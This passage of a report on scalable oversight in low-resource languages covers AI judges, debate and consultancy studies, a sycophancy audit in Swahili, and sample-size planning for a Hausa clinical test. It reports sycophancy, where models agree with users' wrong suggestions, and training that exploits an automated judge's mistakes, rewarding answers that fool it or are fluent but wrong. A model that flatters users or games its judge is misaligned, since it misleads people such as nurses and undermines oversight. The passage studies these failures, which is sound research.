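How much harm a judge does in training depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose one judge makes random mistakes and has an 85% chance of being right on each question. The correct answer still earns more reward on average than the wrong one, so the model gradually learns it. A second judge is also right 85% of the time, but it has a false belief about the other 15% of questions. It rewards the wrong answer to those questions every time, and more training makes the model more certain of that answer. A developer who measured only accuracy would see no difference between the two judges.

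Training can also seek out a judge's random mistakes. Pombal and colleagues had M-Prometheus choose the best of 30 answers from a small model, in French, Chinese and Hindi. With the best of the three versions of M-Prometheus, another automated judge preferred the chosen answers to the originals about 66% of the time on average across the three languages. The method therefore seems to improve answers, unless the two judges share the same tastes. But suppose all 30 answers are wrong and the judge accepts each with an independent probability of 2%. The chance that at least one gets through is

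1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A developer who kept the approved answers as training data would then collect the ones that had fooled the judge.

Training a model on scores from a judge like the trained Latxa model could also make its Basque smoother without making it more accurate, because that judge became better at judging readability and worse at judging facts. In Hausa, the same problem would give the nurse more fluent answers that still contain the wrong doses.

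Using a different model as judge should help here too. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when the two were less alike. They attribute this to the weaker model's labels containing information that the stronger model lacks. For medical questions in Hausa, a judge trained on Nigerian guidelines might therefore be a better choice than a second general model, even if the general model scored higher on average.

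## Debates tested in several languages, and how to test a low-resource judge

To find out whether debate helps the nurse, someone has to test the whole process by having people read debates in Hausa, or another low-resource language, and give verdicts on questions with known answers. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have done this. The closest studies use automated judges or measure something other than the judge's accuracy.

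### Debate in several languages with an automated judge

*Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) comes closest to testing debate in low-resource languages. In its system, two expert models each defend the answer they believe, and a weaker "blind" model picks the winner. Debate consistently outperformed a single expert across six tasks, in multilingual settings and settings with images. Ranaldi and Ranaldi also used the weaker model's judgments to train the experts.

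The abstract doesn't include the languages' names or any figures, so it's unclear whether debate helped equally in every language. Beating a single expert also doesn't necessarily mean better oversight.

The format has another limitation, which is that the experts debate only when they disagree. In an invented example, two experts answer 100 questions about doses:

| | Questions | One expert alone is right | Right after the debate |
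|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | 80 | 68 | 68 (no debate) |
| Experts disagree | 20 | 9 | 14 |
| All questions | 100 | 77 | 82 |

Debate adds 25 percentage points on the disputed questions but only five overall. It doesn't help with the 12 questions on which both experts give the same wrong answer, and there could be more such questions in Hausa.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar system for questions about images. The experts can see the image and the judge can't, and they debate only when they disagree. Debate did better than consultancy or either expert alone. The judge is in a position like that of a nurse without the dosing chart, but the judge was again a model.

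### Questioning a model that agrees with the user

*Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent* (Pucci and Ranaldi, 2025) gives figures for Swahili from a different kind of oversight. It studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers added a wrong suggestion to each question, such as "I believe the answer is 69". An auditor model then questioned the answering model for three rounds about its evidence, its assumptions and whether it was just repeating the user's view. After that, the auditor wrote a corrected answer.

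The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Model | Language | Question alone | With a wrong suggestion | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 83.2% | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | Swahili | 70.4% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 76.0% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Swahili | 55.6% | 26.8% | 55.6% |

The wrong suggestion lowered scores more in Swahili than in English, and the audit reversed almost exactly that loss. GPT-4o recovered 41 points in Swahili and 22 in English. But compared with asking the question without a suggestion, the audit added only 0.6 points in Swahili and 1.6 in English, so it did not narrow the gap between the languages.

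The suggestions were also always wrong, so an auditor could have done well just by distrusting the user. A nurse's guess about a dose will often be right, so a fair test would include correct suggestions too.

Results varied with the auditor. Pucci and Ranaldi mostly used Qwen3-32B, which reached 85.4% when it audited GPT-4o's answers to a general-knowledge test. Four models with about 8 billion parameters, closer to what an offline clinic could run, reached 73–77%.

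### How arguments develop in different languages

Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, examined the arguments themselves. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, debated in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, using 71 motions from a university debating championship. Each debate had eight turns. For a given motion, each model played the same role in every language, because otherwise a difference between languages could come from a stronger model speaking last in one of them.

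Lai wanted to know whether later turns brought new arguments or went back to old ones. A model split each turn into one to four arguments, and an embedding model turned each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Lai then compared each argument with every earlier one in the same debate and kept the highest similarity. For a turn with n arguments,

score = (1/n) × Σ (similarity of each argument to its closest earlier argument)

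Suppose a debater makes two arguments about a dose. If their closest earlier arguments have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the turn scores 0.7.

Chinese debates scored about 0.05 higher than English ones with all three embedding models that Lai tried. Whether debates in the other four languages scored above or below English ones depended on the embedding model.

A high similarity score doesn't always mean pointless repetition, because a rebuttal such as "Three tablets is not the dose for 38 kg" closely resembles the claim it refutes. When annotators labelled pairs of arguments as repetitive or not, their labels correlated only weakly with the similarity scores (0.195). Most of the difference between the Chinese and English scores disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English, falling from 0.047 to 0.009 with the main embedding model. It was 0.014 when the English debates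 were also translated into another language and back. Much of the original difference therefore probably comes from the Chinese wording, or from how the embedding model represents Chinese.

Lai also told the debaters to add something new in every turn. Similarity fell in every language, but an automated judge found clear improvements in engagement and final argument quality only in English, not in Chinese. A prompt change that improves debates in English therefore may not improve them in Hausa.

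The motions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether repetition leads judges to wrong verdicts. Lai also chose widely supported languages to avoid confusing differences in debating style with poor command of a language. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) included Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin among the seven languages of its 8,400 debate prompts, but it measured bias in what the models wrote, and no judge had to find a right answer.

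### Discussions that end in a vote

Many papers use "debate" to mean a group discussion in which several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning, revise their answers and take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that such discussions can lower accuracy, even when strong models outnumber weak ones, and that they always did so on a test of common sense. That is a reason for caution about group discussion, but weak evidence about whether two opposing arguments would help a judge such as a nurse.

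*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) combined discussion with a judge. Two small models read short stories and decided whether the characters' behaviour fitted the etiquette of one of 75 countries. They then exchanged feedback and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, gave the final answer.

The small models averaged about 67% alone, and the whole system averaged 76.3%. Gemma 2 27B scored 79.2% by itself, so the oversight gain was −2.9 points. The system was still useful, since a few pairs of small models matched or slightly beat the larger one. But the judge was stronger than the debaters, while in scalable oversight the judge is weaker. The study also varied the culture rather than the language.

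Debate results can look good because the judge is strong. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares several ways to end a discussion among models. On general-knowledge questions, small models did best when a strong model gave the final verdict, as the researchers had expected given the judge's strength. The advantage shrank on legal and multi-step questions and when the debaters were stronger.

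### Designing a test with human judges

A test in Hausa should measure how much of the English oversight gain disappears:

loss = (English accuracy with debate − English accuracy alone) − (Hausa accuracy with debate − Hausa accuracy alone)

If debate raises accuracy from 50% to 66% in English and from 50% to 58% in Hausa, the gains are 16 and 8 points, so the loss in Hausa relative to English is 8 points. The English gain is realistic because it matches the 16 points Carro and colleagues measured, but the Hausa figure is invented.

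The test needs these groups of judges:

| Group | Judges read | Models argue in |
|---|---|---|
| English alone | question and two answers in English | – |
| English debate | the same, plus a debate in English | English |
| Hausa alone | question and two answers in Hausa | – |
| Hausa debate | the same, plus a debate in Hausa | Hausa |
| Translated debate | the same, plus a debate in Hausa | English, then a model translates |
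| English and Hausa consultancy | the same, plus one model's case | the judge's language |

The comparison of judging alone, debate and consultancy follows Kenton and colleagues. The translated debates help to locate the problem. If judges gain 8 points from debates in Hausa and 16 from translated ones, the models probably argue worse in Hausa. If they gain 8 from both, the cause may be something both sets of debates share, such as the questions or how the judges read. Translation errors could also reduce the gain as much as the models' weak Hausa does, so a bilingual clinician should correct some of the translated debates for comparison.

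#### Questions and debates

Half of the questions could be written in English and cover general medicine, such as how a drug dose depends on weight. Hausa-speaking clinicians would write the other half in Hausa about local practice, such as which combined tablets the clinics stock. Professionals would then translate each half into the other language. If every question were written in English first, only the Hausa judges would have to cope with translation errors. The researchers should report the loss separately for each half, because the models may know far less about local practice.

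Each question needs one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the time. A pharmacist should check both answers against the guidelines. The researchers should also drop ambiguous questions before seeing any verdicts. Lai flagged doubtful translations but kept them in the main analysis, then found that the results barely changed without them. The same approach would work here.

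The debates should follow the same rules in both languages. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words and had both write at the same time, because an earlier study had found that judges favoured the second speaker. They also ran each debate with the order swapped. They told the debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise start to agree with each other. A Hausa test should check that 100 words allow as full an argument in Hausa as in English. It should also give debaters in both languages the same dosing chart to quote.

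#### Who the judges are

Comparing nurses in London with nurses in Kano would mix the effect of language with the effects of training, workload and experience of AI. Subtracting each group's accuracy without a debate from its accuracy with one removes some of these differences, but not all, because one group may also learn more from the same debate.

The main comparison should therefore randomly assign bilingual nurses in northern Nigeria to English or Hausa. Each nurse should work in only one language, since people can carry their trust in a model from one language to another. But bilingual nurses may read English better than their colleagues, and randomly assigning them can't show how debate works for nurses who read only Hausa. A separate group of those nurses could judge the Hausa and translated debates. A group of native English speakers would make the results easier to compare with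 earlier studies.

The researchers should record the judges' language skills and subject knowledge. They should also record how they chose the judges and how much they paid them, as Doğruöz and colleagues recommend in their checklist.

The judges should also say how confident they are. In Carro and colleagues' data, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right. Only about 28% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but 75% of those were right. A clinic might act on confident verdicts and ask a pharmacist about the rest, but only if confidence predicts accuracy as well in Hausa.

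#### What the judges already believe

Judges' starting beliefs can lower their accuracy independently of language. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after an English debate between two copies of GPT-4o. They selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

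Among people with mainstream views, debate corrected about 43% of wrong answers and spoiled about 13% of right ones. Suppose debate had exactly these effects in both English and Hausa, but the groups started at different levels:

| Right before the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26 points | 5 points | +21 points |
| 70% | 13 points | 9 points | +4 points |

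If the English judges started at 40% and the Hausa judges at 70%, the test would show a loss of 17 points even though debate worked identically in both languages. Researchers should use a pilot to choose questions on which both groups start at about the same level. They need different people for the main test, because a group chosen for its low scores tends to improve on a second test even without a debate. They should also report corrections and spoiled answers separately.

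#### What consultancy adds

Consultancy shows whether poor Hausa makes a misleading model less persuasive. Rahman and colleagues found that 75% of judges who began with the wrong answer switched when the consultant argued for the right one, while 51% of judges who began with the right answer switched when the consultant argued for a wrong one. If switches to the wrong answer fell much more in Hausa than switches to the right one, the models' weak Hausa would be protecting the nurse from being misled.

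The researchers should also test open consultancy, since a model in a clinic would normally recommend the dose it considers right.

### How many judgments the test needs

The simplest version of the test uses four separate groups, with one judgment from each person: English alone, English debate, Hausa alone and Hausa debate. Each judgment is right or wrong, so when accuracy is close to 50%, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With n judgments per group, the variance of the measured loss is

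4 × 0.25/n = 1/n

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For that, the loss has to be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. To detect a loss of 8 points,

n = (2.8/0.08)² = 1,225

That makes 4,900 judgments across the four groups. Detecting the 16-point English gain alone would take only about 153 judgments in each of two groups. The loss is half as large as that gain, which quadruples the number needed per group, and it depends on four uncertain accuracies instead of two, which doubles the number again.

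Testing each language separately and comparing whether each gain is significant would not avoid this problem. Suppose debate really adds 12 points in both languages, and each group has 200 judgments. The researchers would find a significant gain in one language but not the other about 44% of the time. They might then wrongly conclude that debate fails in Hausa.

#### Asking before and after

The test needs far fewer people if each judge answers before and after the debate. A judge's result is +1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for abandoning a right one and 0 for no change. If a share d of the judges change their answers and the gain is g, the variance of the results is d − g².

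In Rahman and colleagues' study, 24% of judgments changed among people with mainstream views and 28% among sceptics. With 26% in both languages and gains of 16 and 8 points,

n = (2.8/0.08)² × [(0.26 − 0.16²) + (0.26 − 0.08²)] ≈ 600

That is 600 people per language, or 1,200 in all instead of 4,900. The test no longer needs separate groups to judge alone, and most people give the same answer twice, so their results vary less.

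| Loss to detect | Four separate groups, total | Before and after, total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points (English gains 16, Hausa 0) | 1,225 | 300 |
| 8 points (English gains 16, Hausa 8) | 4,900 | 1,200 |
| 4 points (English gains 16, Hausa 12) | 19,600 | 4,700 |

A Hausa version of Carro and colleagues' study would need more judges than the original to reliably detect a loss of the gain seen in English. Their percentages imply that 92 people judged debates in the condition with the 16-point gain. With 92 people per language, even the before-and-after method could reliably detect only a loss of about 20 points or more, which is larger than the whole English gain.

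Answering before the debate can also affect the result. Some people may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, and others may correct a mistake just by looking again. To check for this, the researchers could have another group in each language answer twice without a debate. If 10% of that group changed their answers, with no overall gain, subtracting its results would raise the total to about 3,400 and cancel much of the saving. A small group would be enough to check for a large effect. Any effect that is the same in both languages cancels out of the loss.

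The translated debates need about 600 more people, and consultancy needs at least 600 in each language, bringing the total to at least 3,000. Consultancy may need more than 600 per language, because 35–38% of judgments in Rahman and colleagues' study changed after it.

#### Several debates per judge

Finding 600 bilingual nurses for each language would be very difficult, so each nurse may have to judge several debates. But as with the health workers in Rajasthan, several verdicts from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. If each judge gives m verdicts and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same person, the number of judgments must grow by a factor of

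1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each nurse judges eight debates and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The main comparison then needs 2,040 judgments instead of 1,200, but only 255 nurses, or about 128 per language. Debates in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes on average, so each nurse would need about an hour and a half.

The number of questions also matters. If 128 nurses all judged the same eight debates, one mistranslated question could change the result, and nobody would know whether the loss applied to other questions. Spreading the judgments over at least 100 questions, with the same questions in both languages, would make the result more reliable. The analysis should account for differences between questions as well as between judges.

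A pilot with about 50 nurses could show how often nurses change their answers in Hausa, how similar each nurse's verdicts are and which questions are unclear, though it would be too small to measure an 8-point loss. The researchers could then replace the assumed 26% and 0.1 with their own figures before recruiting everyone else.
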